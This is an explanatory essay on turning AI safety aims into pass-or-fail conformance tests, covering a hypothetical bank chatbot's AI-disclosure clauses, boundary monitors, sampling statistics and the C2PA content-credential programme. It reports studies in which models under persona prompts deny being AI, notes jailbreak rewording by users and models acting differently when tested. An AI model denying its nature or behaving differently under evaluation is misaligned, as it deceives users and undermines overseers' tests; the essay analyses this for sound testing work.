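# AI safety requirements that can be tested pass or fail at the interface

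## Interface requirements, behavioural properties and conformance tests

A safety requirement for an AI product is a rule about what the product must or must not do. Some requirements concern only what passes into or out of the product, such as the signature attached to a generated picture, the label on a synthetic video, the log entry for an AI agent's action, or the token the agent uses to access someone's calendar. Others concern how the model inside the product behaves, such as whether it tells the truth or refuses to help someone commit a poisoning.

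Telecommunications engineers have worked for decades with rules about what passes in and out of equipment. Equipment from different makers has to exchange messages, so it follows a protocol, a written set of rules for those messages, and a laboratory checks each product against the protocol. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, first issued a general method for these checks in 1988, as X.290. Much of the vocabulary used here comes from the revision that ITU (1995) prepared jointly with the standards bodies ISO and IEC, and which ITU lists as in force. Under that revision, a real system has to meet only a standard's requirements on external behaviour, even where the standard also describes internal workings.

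An *interface requirement* is a requirement on what crosses a system's boundary (a message, file, record or token) that a tester can check without judging the model's conduct, such as "Every generated image carries a valid signed manifest". The manifest is a block of signed data containing statements about a file's origin and edits, in a format from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A *behavioural property* is a property of how a model acts over an open-ended range of inputs, such as "The model does not deceive its user".

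A program can check an image file for a manifest and verify the signature, and another tester with the same file and settings will get the same result. It is harder to test whether a model deceived anyone in a conversation, because a model can say something false by mistake or mislead with a true statement. The answer depends on what the user already knew and, on most accounts of deception, on something inside the model that can't be seen in the transcript, so two careful graders can disagree.

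The second case lacks a *test oracle*, the rule or reference that decides whether an observed output is correct. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) defines an oracle as a function D that takes a sequence of inputs and observed responses and returns true or false, though it may have no answer for some sequences. Ideally D would accept exactly what an imaginary perfect oracle G, the ground truth, accepts, but in general no oracle does. For the manifest, a signature-checking program comes close, because the clause itself defines what is correct. For deception, no program stands in for G, so people have to judge the output. Barr and colleagues describe people as the final source when no automatic oracle is adequate.

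They also allow for a probabilistic oracle, which returns a number between 0 and 1. If it is more accurate than a fair coin by a fixed margin, a tester can reach any level of confidence by consulting it often enough. A panel of human graders might serve, but only if their errors are independent. They may not be, because a lie that fools one grader has a fair chance of fooling the next. So a figure for a model's honesty is an imperfect judge's estimate, based on a sample of the conversations the model might have.

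Like a behavioural property, an interface requirement on "every generated image" covers an unlimited number of cases, of which a tester checks perhaps a few hundred. A generator that signs its JPEG files but not its PNG files will pass any test that uses only JPEGs. The advantage of the interface requirement is that each image definitely passes or fails, and anyone who later receives the image can repeat the check.

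### Hashes, signatures, certificates and revocation

The word "valid" in the manifest example depends on some cryptography, which a very small file can illustrate. Suppose a picture agency called Northlight publishes a caption that reads only "hello".

A *hash* is a short, fixed-length number that a public formula computes from a file of any size. The same bytes always give the same hash, but changing one letter gives an unrelated one. With the common formula SHA-256, for example, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given file, so a hash is a good way to identify a file's contents. It does not show who made the file, because a forger who replaces the caption can easily compute a new hash.

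Northlight needs a *digital signature* for that. The agency holds two matching keys, both very large numbers: a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it gives to everyone. Its software combines the caption's hash with the private key to produce the signature. A reader's software recomputes the hash from the caption it received, then uses the public key to check the signature against that hash. The check fails if someone has altered the caption or signed it with another key. If the check succeeds, somebody with access to Northlight's private key signed exactly these bytes, though the caption may still be false.

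The reader still has to know that the public key belongs to Northlight and not an impostor. A *certificate* is a signed file that ties a public key to a name and gives an expiry date. A *certificate authority*, an organisation that verifies applicants' identities, issues and signs it. The reader's software has a list of trusted authorities and accepts Northlight's certificate if its signature leads back to one of them. The reliability of this check therefore depends on who compiles the list and how carefully the authorities check applicants.

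Suppose a thief copies Northlight's private key. The thief's forgeries will pass the signature check because their signatures are mathematically valid. The remedy is *revocation*, in which Northlight alerts the authority, and the authority withdraws the certificate before it expires and publishes the withdrawal, either in a list or in reply to queries. This protects only readers whose software checks for revocation. A program that works offline, or skips the check to save time, will go on accepting forgeries. Software can safely continue to accept captions that Northlight signed before the theft only if an independent timestamp shows when they were signed, since a thief can backdate forgeries by setting a clock back.

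### From a clause to a verdict

A *conformance test* is a fixed procedure that compares a product with a clause of a specification and returns pass or fail. Such a clause might read, "The generator MUST attach a manifest with a valid signature to every image that it exports." The capitals are a convention of internet standards. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines MUST as an absolute requirement and MAY as truly optional. SHOULD means that an implementer may have valid reasons to ignore the item in particular circumstances, but must weigh the full implications first. *RFC 2119 Clarification* (Leiba, 2017) adds that the words have these meanings only when written in capitals.

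A product that breaks a MUST fails, but one that ignores a SHOULD may still conform, and nobody outside the company can see whether it considered the consequences first. A safety feature specified with SHOULD is therefore close to optional in a pass-or-fail test. However, specification writers cannot use MUST for everything. Bradner reserved it for what products need in order to work together and for limits on behaviour that could cause harm, and ruled out using it to impose a preferred method on implementers.

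*What is this thing called Conformance?*, a 2001 bulletin from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how to derive tests from a specification. The test writer first breaks the specification into test assertions, each covering one simple function with a consequence that a tester can observe. The writer then states a purpose for each test and builds a test case to carry it out, so that every test traces back to a statement in the specification. The example clause yields at least three assertions: the exported file contains a manifest, the signature matches the file's contents, and the certificate leads to a listed authority that has not revoked it.

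In one possible test case for the signature, the tester installs version 4.2 of the generator, asks for a red bicycle, exports the result as a PNG file and opens it in a checking program that the generator's maker did not write. That program is the oracle. The expected result, which the tester wrote down beforehand, is "signature valid". ITU requires a test case to assign an unambiguous verdict to every observable outcome and to be able to run on its own.

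The bicycle is a *positive case*, an ordinary input to which the product should respond in the ordinary way. A *negative case* supplies a faulty input and checks that the product responds as the specification requires. Negative cases matter most for the receiving software, which reads manifests and reports on them, because software that reported every file as valid would otherwise pass. The tester alters one pixel after signing, or signs with a revoked certificate or one from an unlisted authority, and the software must reject each file.

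Three verdicts are possible under X.290:

- *Pass*: the outcome gives evidence of conformance to the requirement that the test is about, and the tester saw nothing else that breaks the specification.
- *Fail*: the outcome demonstrates non-conformance, or includes at least one event that breaks the specification, even if the test was about something else.
- *Inconclusive*: the outcome supports neither verdict. The network might drop, say, before the checking software can ask whether a certificate is still good.

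Any outcome not covered by the test case is logged as a test error or an abnormal ending and gets no verdict. ITU also wants written rules for when a laboratory may repeat a test case before recording the result, presumably because a laboratory free to repeat tests could keep going until it got a pass.

The same test on the same product should give the same verdict each time. ITU concedes that, in practice, a complete test suite may not reproduce exactly, and asks laboratories to log every input and output so that others can review the result. Generative AI can produce a different bicycle from the same prompt on every run, but this hardly affects tests of the manifest, because the test oracle does not evaluate the bicycle.

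### What a pass means

Conformance testing looks for faults, an approach NIST calls falsification testing. *Conformance Testing 101*, NIST's short guide for people who develop tests for voting systems, explains that a product that fails a test does not conform, but one that passes every test may still violate the specification somewhere the tests did not cover. There are too many possible inputs and combinations of requirements to test them all. The test suite for XML, a standard format for structured text, already had over 2,000 files in 2001, and NIST claimed only that such suites provide a level of confidence, which grows with the number and variety of inputs.

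A pass therefore means that these tests found no fault in this version. If the maker ships an update, the pass still applies only to the version tested.

The tests can cover less than a buyer would expect. Before testing begins, the supplier fills in an implementation conformance statement, ITU's term for a list of the capabilities that the product implements, and the laboratory tests the product only against the requirements for those capabilities. The laboratory and its client also agree on which part of the system to test. A generator whose statement covers still images can legitimately pass even if it doesn't sign the video it exports, unless the specification makes signed video mandatory. Anyone judging a pass needs to see the statement as well as the verdict. As ITU defines it, a conformance test does not cover speed, robustness, reliability or anything that the specification leaves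 out.

### Four questions that a pass can blur

People who hear that a product "passed" tend to hear more than the tester said. Four questions are at stake:

1. Does the product meet the specification?
2. Is the specification sound, so that a product which met it in full would do what its authors wanted?
3. Do people use the product as the specification assumes?
4. Does that use reduce harm?

Conformance testing mainly shows whether a product meets its specification. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026), a guide for people who draft standards and regulations, defines its subject as a demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled. Such a demonstration does not show whether the requirements were the right ones. The guide also treats the requirements on a product, the methods for checking them and the rules for issuing certificates as separate kinds of provision. This separation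 is useful when something goes wrong, because a weak clause needs a different fix from a lax laboratory.

Conformance testers mostly cannot tell whether the specification itself is sound. ITU accepts that conformance testing cannot prove anything about a protocol's logical design, except indirectly. Testing can still help improve a specification. According to NIST, people who compare products with a specification line by line often find errors and ambiguities in the text, which they can report to its writers. But a specification can also have flaws that no reading of its text would reveal. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms, reported no immediate threat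 to the public, and said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, the newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. They also said the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. A product that faithfully implemented one of the affected algorithms could therefore have passed its conformance tests for years.

A conformance test does not cover how a product is used after it leaves the laboratory. A newspaper might buy a conforming generator and publish the pictures on a website whose server compresses each one and drops the manifest. The test report on the generator would still be correct, but readers would get pictures with no manifest. ITU expressly excludes an implementation's environment from the verdict. A drafter can make some of this testable, for instance by forbidding any setting that switches signing off or by writing a separate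 specification for web servers, but no clause can make the newspaper buy a server that conforms to it.

Whether the requirement reduces harm also depends on what people do. Even if the generator conforms, the specification is sound and the manifest reaches the reader intact, the reader may never look at it, and a forger can choose a generator that signs nothing. Measuring the requirement's effect means comparing what happens with and without it. The result may differ from the conformance verdict. For example, a generator that signs 97 of every 100 images fails the clause, but its signatures might still help an investigator trace fakes.

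## Turning a safety aim into a clause that a test can fail

Laws tend to state safety aims in terms that a laboratory cannot test directly. Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that those people "are informed" that they are dealing with an AI. A tester cannot observe whether a person is informed, so someone has to turn the duty into a clause about something visible.

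A drafter can turn a safety aim into a testable clause in seven steps: name the harm, find the boundary that the harmful event must cross, state a condition that a tester can observe there, choose the test oracle, set a threshold, write a negative test, and record which parts of the aim the clause leaves out. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain what Article 50(1) covers but do not prescribe a technique. The Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* covers only marks and labels on content, so it contains no clause for chatbots that a drafter could copy.

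Suppose a bank called Calder builds a customer-service chatbot and offers it on its website, in its app and on its telephone line. Calder is the provider under the Act because it built the system and runs it under its own name.

### From the harm to the clause

"Lack of transparency" is too vague to draft a clause from. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) lists more specific harms. People who don't realise that they are talking to an AI may share sensitive information, trust its advice too much or fall for a fraud. Calder's main worry is that a customer will mistake the chatbot's guess about a mortgage penalty for an employee's answer and act on it. So the clause has to require the notice before the advice, because a notice at the end of the chat is useless to a customer who has already repaid the mortgage.

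The harm can happen only if a message written by the model reaches the customer, so the boundary is the point where messages leave Calder's systems for a screen or a telephone. A boundary between the model and the bank's own software would be a mistake, because a notice could cross it and never appear on the screen. The drafter also has to list every route across the boundary, including emails, text messages and the chat window that Calder has embedded in an estate agent's website. Schneider gives the same advice in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) about a rule that forbids a program to send messages after reading a file. There may be many ways to send a message, some deep in the system, and the definition of "send" must include them all.

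The observable condition might then read:

*Clause A. On every route listed in Annex 1, the application MUST NOT deliver a model-generated message to a person before it has delivered the approved notice in the same conversation.*

The approved notice could be "You are interacting with an AI system" on a screen and a spoken equivalent on the phone. The European Commission accepts both forms but not a distinctive tone by itself.

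Clause A is stricter than the Act, which requires no notice where the AI's nature is obvious to a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person. No program can apply that test, so the drafter leaves the exception out. As a result, some users will see a notice telling them what they already know. This matters little here, because the European Commission limits the exception to cases where almost no doubt remains, and a bank's public helpdesk would not qualify.

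For the website, the oracle can be a program that records what the browser displays, and in what order, and checks that the exact approved words appear above the first model-generated message. The exact wording matters because if Calder could choose any text that "adequately informs" customers, a person would have to judge each version. The drafter can check the oracle against notices that the European Commission considers insufficient on their own: a disclosure buried in the terms and conditions, an invisible watermark, a chatbot described only as an "assistant", a general statement that "Services on this website use AI", and a technical one such as "this system uses LLMs". An oracle that passes any of these is faulty. Finding out whether customers notice and understand the approved words requires separate tests with people.

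The threshold for Clause A is zero failures, because ordinary code displays the notice and nothing about it should depend on chance. The drafter still has to set the number of test cases. Covering every combination of six routes, four languages and three ways of starting (a new conversation, a resumed one, and a handover from a human employee) requires 72 cases.

In the negative test, the tester blocks the file that contains the notice and then asks about the mortgage penalty. A conforming application withholds the model's answer and may offer a human instead. An application that answers anyway would pass all 72 ordinary cases, but its customers would not see the notice whenever the file failed to load.

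Finally, the drafter records what Clause A leaves out:

- Some customers will not read the notice. The European Commission mentions "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring notices that appear everywhere.
- Others will read it and forget. One prominent notice is usually enough, in the Commission's view, but riskier settings, including financial advice, are likely to need reminders. Calder could add a clause requiring one after every 20 messages.
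- A fraudster who builds a chatbot to impersonate a bank will ignore the clause altogether.
- The clause does not cover what the chatbot replies when a customer asks whether it is human.

The last omission is serious because the European Commission also expects a system to disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks what it is.

### When the customer asks whether the chatbot is human

The application displays the notice, but the model writes the answer to the customer's question. Several experiments have measured how often models disclose that they are AI, and the results depend heavily on the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a company gives a model before the customer's first message.

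Gausen and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, put 20 wordings of the question to each of six text models under 35 system prompts, ten times each, which gave 7,000 answers per model. Another AI model graded the answers and counted evasions as failures. *RealityTest* (2026), from the same institute, took its questions from 784 participants in 49 countries instead of from researchers. Participants read a description of a situation, read or heard the last message in a conversation, and then wrote or spoke the reply they would use to find out whether they were dealing with an AI. The experimenters then put the direct questions to 17 text models and six speech models playing roles such as a bank's customer-service agent.

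In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) tested disclosure less directly. He gave 16 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, roles such as neurosurgeon or financial adviser and asked how they had acquired their expertise. He then counted how many of their 19,200 answers included any acknowledgement of being an AI. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, told three commercial models to keep up a human persona and asked each model five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times.

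| Experiment | Instructions to the model | Answers that disclosed AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gausen and colleagues | Be a helpful assistant | Almost 100% for most models |
| | Play a named person | Under 50% for most models |
| | Play a named person and never say you are AI | Under 1.5% for every text model |
| *RealityTest* | Play a role, with nothing said about disclosure | 8% to 92% in text, 10% to 57% in speech, depending on the model |
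| | Play a role and never say you are AI (best models only) | 3% to 27% |
| Diep | No role, or a plain AI assistant | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| | Play a human professional | 36.2% on average |
| *Love, Lies, and Language Models* | Keep up a human persona | 0% |

Newer models have since replaced many of those tested and may answer differently. But the gap between rows is so wide that a figure for a model without its system prompt is weak evidence of how a product will behave. Calder's tester should use the system prompt that customers will get.

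Adding one sentence to that prompt can increase disclosure. When Diep added "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the neurosurgeon role, disclosure rose from 22.7% to 66.6%, whereas a general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2%. Gausen and colleagues found that a similar sentence did little when a company that wanted to deceive also forbade disclosure in the prompt, with disclosure staying below 25%.

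The choice of questions matters as much as the prompt. In *RealityTest*, the wording of the question explained 26% of the variation in text models' answers and the choice of model only 18%. For speech, the figures were 37% and 10%. Only 31% of the participants' attempts were direct questions at all. Others asked "Are you married?" or "Can we video call?", and it is debatable what an honest customer-service bot owes someone who asks that. A drafter who makes up 20 questions at a desk will therefore get a number that depends on those 20 questions. Calder could instead use the 573 direct typed questions that the experimenters released:

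*Clause B. When a person asks directly whether they are talking to an AI, at least 99% of answers MUST state that they are. The tester draws questions at random from the published set, uses the system prompt of the released product, and must show compliance with 95% confidence.*

Clause B can return a pass or a fail, but it is still a requirement on behaviour, tested by sampling rather than by a direct check. Its oracle is also weaker. The AI grader in *RealityTest* agreed closely with human labels on 305 answers, scoring 0.895 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That may not be enough for a 99% threshold. If a grader wrongly marked 2% of good answers as evasive, a perfect model would appear to break the clause, so people would have to review the flagged answers.

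Calder might try to have the application handle the question again. Gausen and colleagues considered a fixed phrase, such as "AI alert", that would always trigger disclosure. Ordinary code could recognise it, and a tester could check it exactly. They decided against it because it protects only people who know the phrase, would be hard to standardise across languages, and shows an attacker exactly which input to disable. A filter that recognises identity questions in any wording would serve more customers, but this again requires judgement, which a tester can check only on a sample of wordings.

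### What a checker at the boundary can enforce

So far the tester has examined conversations after they happened. Calder could also install a *monitor*, a program at the boundary that inspects each message before it leaves and can block it. Computer scientists worked out decades ago which rules such a program can enforce, and their results are useful when drafting clauses.

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run of a program as an endless sequence of states, and a property as the set of runs that are acceptable. They distinguish two kinds of property:

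- A *safety property* rules out some bad event. If a run σ breaks it, there is a number i such that every possible continuation of σ's first i states breaks it too. In other words, the violation happens at an identifiable point and nothing afterwards can repair it.
- A *liveness property* requires some good event to happen eventually. Every finite beginning of a run has at least one continuation that satisfies it, so it is never too late.

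"Safety" is a technical term here and need not involve harm. Clause A, which requires the notice to come before the model's message, is a safety property because no later notice can change the order once the message has arrived first. "The application will eventually show a notice" is a liveness property. However long the customer has waited, the notice might still come, so no test of finite length can show that the application has broken the clause. A drafter should be suspicious of "eventually" and of any duty to act that has no deadline.

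Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "Show only the bank's standard greeting until the notice appears, and do show the notice" has two parts. The safety part bans anything but the greeting before the notice, so a tester can fail a system that shows something else first. The liveness part requires the notice to appear eventually, and it needs a deadline before a tester can fail a system for not showing it.

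Schneider showed that a monitor that watches a program's steps and halts the program before a violation can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor can observe only the current run so far, and it must reject a bad run after a finite time.

A rule that compares runs cannot be tested by checking one run at a time. Schneider's example is information flow, because whether one value reveals another depends on what would have happened in other runs. A ban on giving customers worse advice because of their ethnicity has the same structure. No single conversation shows a violation, so a tester has to compare many.

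Stopping is always allowed. An application that never shows anything complies perfectly with Clause A. Calder therefore needs a companion clause, such as "The application MUST show the notice within five seconds of the customer opening the chat." The deadline makes this a safety property, which a tester with a stopwatch can fail. A monitor still cannot enforce it, because, as Schneider observes of a similar rule, halting a program does not stop the clock. (A monitor that can insert messages as well as block them is more powerful, and could send the notice itself before it forwards the model's first reply.)

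The monitor also has to be trustworthy. Since the early 1970s, security engineers have used the term *reference monitor* for a checker that meets three conditions: the system always invokes it, nobody can tamper with it, and it is small enough for people to verify completely. Calder's could be small enough for a reviewer to read in an afternoon. It only needs to store whether the notice has gone out in each conversation and block the model's output until it has.

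The other two conditions depend on the rest of the system. If the telephone line runs on older software that bypasses the monitor, its callers get no protection. If the chatbot can run code on the same server, it must not be able to alter the record showing that the notice has gone out. The condition on size is also why Clause B does not fit this design. A monitor that decided whether an answer honestly discloses the use of AI would probably have to contain a language model, which nobody can verify by reading it.

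### What a clean sample shows

Suppose the model fails each trial independently with probability *p*. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that result would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that no patient in a trial has had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30, and also advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. The same question applies to AI tests, because a grader that overlooks evasive answers can miss failures.

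If 30,000 trials produce no failure, the upper bound on the failure probability is 1 in 10,000. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates the expected number of failures by multiplying the failure probability by the number of queries. For a popular chatbot with a million conversations a day, the bound still allows 100 failures a day. To lower that to one a day, the tester would need three million trials without a failure, and would have to repeat them for the next version of the model.

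Clause B requires much less. A tester who sees no failure in 299 trials can declare, with 95% confidence, that at least 99% of answers comply. If the clause allows one failure in the sample, the tester needs 473 trials. A model that fails once in 1,000 answers, a tenth of the rate the clause allows, still has about a 26% chance of failing the 299-trial test. A model that fails once in 100 answers has a 5% chance of passing each attempt but about an even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts, so the clause has to limit repeat attempts.

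*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) shows that, for any scoring rule and any limit on the number of independent trials, there is a harm rate below which a clean result is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. The harm rate also depends on the scoring rule, since a stricter judge counts more answers as harmful.

The 3/*n* bound also assumes that the trials resemble later use, and users can break that assumption deliberately. Someone who wants instructions for making chlorine gas tries different wordings until one works, then reuses it and perhaps posts it online. The tester's estimate of 1 in 10,000 may have been correct for ordinary users, while this user's success rate is close to 100%. For Clause B, the adversary may be the company that writes the system prompt. In *RealityTest*, Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed in close to 90% of answers when it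 was given no role, and in fewer than 5% after a one-sentence instruction not to disclose.

Conditions can change even when nobody intends harm. Calder may rewrite its prompt, attract customers who ask in Hindi, or switch to a newer model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) gives this shift as one of two reasons why tests miss failures. The other is that users send far more queries than testers do. More sophisticated statistics do not remove the problem. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) puts an upper bound on the chance of meeting a kind of failure that no test has revealed. However, its simulations repeatedly drew 3,000 sessions at random from a fixed collection of 4,961, so the test conditions matched the conditions of use exactly, which no tester of a public chatbot can arrange.

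The trials are also not always independent. Thirty thousand runs of the same ten questions give little evidence about how a model handles other questions. Each question still needs more than one run, because a model can fail on a prompt it has previously passed. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that models given a fixed prompt repeatedly failed some of the time. About 5.5% of runs failed even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from word choice. A model that detects a test may also behave differently during it, in which case extra trials mostly add evidence about its behaviour in tests.

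Testing Clause A still involves some sampling. Calder's tester tried 72 cases, and if those were random draws from everything customers might do, the rule of three would allow a failure rate of about 4%, which is worse than the bound for Clause B. Knowing how the application works justifies more confidence. The notice does not depend on what the customer types, so the cases that matter are few enough to list, and a reviewer can read the code that handles them. The list may still be incomplete. For example, the link in a text message might open the chat without showing the notice, and the tester would miss this if nobody thought to try the link. Once someone tries it, the fault will probably appear every time. After the repair, the tester can add that case to the list and run it again, whereas a repair to the model would mean drawing another 299 questions.

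## Testing a content credential: the C2PA conformance programme

Unlike Calder's hypothetical clauses, content credentials have a real specification, a public list of conforming products and a critical security analysis by outsiders. C2PA, a standards body within the Linux Foundation, published the first version of the specification in December 2021. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), it drew on two earlier projects, Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative and Project Origin from the BBC and Microsoft. Adobe's editing software and some cameras and image generators now attach credentials to their files.

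Version 2.3 of C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification, dated 5 January 2026, explains in detail how a product makes a credential. Version 2.4 followed in April.

### One photograph, from camera to verdict

Suppose a photographer for the Northlight picture agency photographs a flooded street with a camera that supports C2PA. The camera first writes *assertions*, which are statements about the file. They might give the camera's model, include a thumbnail and record that the camera created the picture. An AI image generator would write an assertion that an AI model made the picture.

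One assertion has to be a *hard binding*, a hash that ties the manifest to this file. The camera can't hash the whole file, because the manifest inside the JPEG contains the hash, and writing it there would change the bytes the camera had just hashed. So the camera declares an *exclusion range*, a stretch of bytes for the hash to skip. If the file has 4,000,000 bytes and the camera excludes the 60,000 that hold the manifest, the hash covers the other 3,940,000. A product may exclude other parts of the file too, including the ordinary metadata in which cameras record their GPS position.

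Next the camera writes a *claim*, which lists the assertions with a hash of each, and signs the claim with its private key. If a forger changes a pixel, the file no longer matches the hard binding. If the forger updates the hard binding to match, its hash no longer matches the one in the claim. If the forger updates the claim too, it no longer matches the signature.

The claim contains two lists of assertions. *Created assertions* are the signer's own statements. *Gathered assertions* come from elsewhere, such as a caption the photographer typed, and the signer does not vouch for them.

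The camera should then, if possible, send a hash of the signature to a time-stamping authority, which returns a signed statement of the time, showing that the signature existed by then. C2PA also recommends that the camera check whether its certificate is still valid and store the result in the manifest, so that a reader's software can check the certificate's status at the time of signing. Both steps need a network connection, which a camera in a flooded street may not have. A manifest without a timestamp stops being valid when the camera's certificate expires or its issuer revokes it.

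An editor at the agency crops the picture. Her software adds a second manifest for the cropped version and should keep the camera's manifest alongside it as the record of an *ingredient*. She can remove some of the camera's assertions, for instance to hide where a source lives, but the new manifest has to record the removal. The specification forbids removing the list of edits or the hard binding.

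A reader finally opens the picture in a *validator*, a program that checks credentials. It recomputes the hashes, checks the signature and follows the certificate back to an authority on C2PA's *trust list*. A separate list covers time-stamping authorities. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) describes three possible results:

- *Trusted*: the credential is intact and the signer is on the trust list.
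- *Valid*: the credential is intact, but the signer may not be on the list.
- *No Content Credentials found*: the file never had a credential, or something removed it.

The blogger Goedecke notes that anyone can sign a photo with a certificate they made themselves, and the signature will be mathematically sound. If a requirement specifies only "a valid credential", a forger could therefore meet it with a home-made certificate. The drafter should require a "trusted" credential instead and name the trust list.

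### How a product gets onto the list

C2PA launched its conformance programme on 4 June 2025. It accepts three kinds of applicant: makers of *generator products*, which attach credentials; makers of *validator products*, which read them; and certificate authorities.

The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* describes the process for developers. The applicant fills in an expression of interest, signs a legal agreement with C2PA, submits evidence such as diagrams and documentation, and answers questions from the programme's staff. The maker of a generator must also describe the product's security architecture, including how it generates and stores keys and resists misconfiguration and attack. The rules are in three documents: the programme document, the security requirements for generators, and a certificate policy for the authorities.

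Generators receive an *assurance level*, C2PA's grade for how well a product protects its signing keys and process. There are two levels so far, and Level 2 is higher. C2PA sets each product's maximum level based on its design, but an individual copy may get a certificate at a lower level. For example, an app might earn Level 2 on a phone with a secure chip but only Level 1 on an older one. The signing certificate includes the level, so a validator can read it from the file.

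C2PA adds each product it accepts to a list that anyone can search with its Conformance Explorer. The maker of a generator can then get signing certificates from an authority on the trust list. By 14 May 2026, C2PA had passed 54 products from 31 companies. More than 120 other companies had expressed interest, and there was a queue.

It is less clear how much testing a listing represents. C2PA tells consumers that an "Administering Authority" vets the products, and its guidance for buyers describes a listing as an independent signal that a product implements the standard correctly. However, Trust Over IP, an industry group that works on digital trust, explains that applicants in the programme's first phase assert their own compliance, because audits are complex and C2PA wanted to launch quickly. These accounts could both be true if staff review the paperwork and the maker vouches for the product,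 but that would not be a conformance test in ITU's sense. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* compares the programme to those for Bluetooth and Wi-Fi, but the comparison does not establish that a laboratory has tested every listed product.

Some products that never joined the programme also produce accepted credentials. Before the programme existed, C2PA used an interim trust list to decide which signers its Verify website would recognise. C2PA closed that list to new entries on 1 January 2026, but certificates already on it keep working until they expire. Anything signed while a certificate was valid will always count as valid under what C2PA calls the legacy trust model. C2PA encourages developers to display these older credentials differently, but a reader who sees only a tick may not know which list the credential relies on.

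Other makers simply declare that they follow the specification. For such products, C2PA advises buyers to ask for a demonstration of how the product attaches credentials, how it marks AI-generated content, which default settings apply credentials automatically, and whether other companies' tools accept the result. This advice is also sensible for listed products, because a listing does not show that a buyer's own publishing system will preserve the manifest.

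### What a trusted credential proves

A "trusted" result shows that someone with access to a listed signer's private key signed this manifest, and that the bytes covered by the hash have not changed since. With a sound timestamp, it also shows that the signature existed by a certain time.

The signer is usually a device or a program. Since version 2.0, in January 2024, C2PA's trust list has been for certificates issued to hardware and software, so Northlight's credential identifies a camera but does not reliably identify who held it. The credential also does not show where the photographer stood. Under the specification, the signer is responsible for a GPS position only if it repeats that position in a created assertion. It is not responsible for a position that appears only in the ordinary metadata, even if the hash covers it.

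C2PA's guiding principles limit the specification to checking that the assertions in a manifest belong to the file, are correctly formed and have not been tampered with. It does not judge whether they are true, so a photograph of a staged flood can have a valid credential. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) add that trust in the content depends on how far the viewer trusts the signer. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) describes files whose credential and watermark contradict each other.

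The absence of a credential proves even less. Screenshots, re-encoding and uploading to most platforms remove manifests, and C2PA concedes that its design offers no protection against complete removal. Most old photographs never had a manifest, since the first consumer camera to attach one, the Leica M11-P, appeared only in October 2023. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore treats the presence of a manifest as evidence, but not its absence.

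C2PA's own guidance for buyers is less careful. It advises caution with content whose credentials are "missing or invalid", as if the two were alike. An invalid credential suggests that something has gone wrong with the file, whereas a missing one is normal. The World Privacy Forum, a privacy research group, points out that the absence of C2PA data can count against a file. This harms people who have older equipment or good reasons not to attach metadata to their pictures.

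### The Nikon Z6 III: a correct signature on a false statement

On 27 August 2025, Nikon released firmware that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs. Eight days later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that a photographer, Adam Horshack, had found that in one shooting mode the camera would accept image data from elsewhere and sign the result as its own, when it should have rejected the picture. Horshack later used the flaw to make the camera sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner.

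The cryptography worked correctly, in that the signature matched the claim and the hash matched the file, but the camera had never photographed a pug in a cockpit. A test suite that only checked signatures on ordinary photographs would have passed the camera. Catching the fault required a negative test, in which the tester tries to get the camera to sign a picture it did not take, and the tester had to think of trying this in that mode.

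It is unclear whether C2PA ever listed the Z6 III as a conforming product. Nikon itself declared that the function "complies with the C2PA standard", and told PetaPixel that it was technically in beta. Neither that declaration nor the press reports on the flaw show that the camera had gone through the conformance programme, which was less than three months old when the firmware came out. The case is good evidence that a valid signature can accompany a false statement, but it shouldn't count as a failure of C2PA's vetting.

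Nikon suspended the service almost at once, and Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025) carried the notice on 5 September. The suspension stopped new users from getting certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing as long as its owner did not connect it to Nikon's cloud service. Nikon therefore had to revoke the certificates as well. Later that month, it told users by email that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued since the launch.

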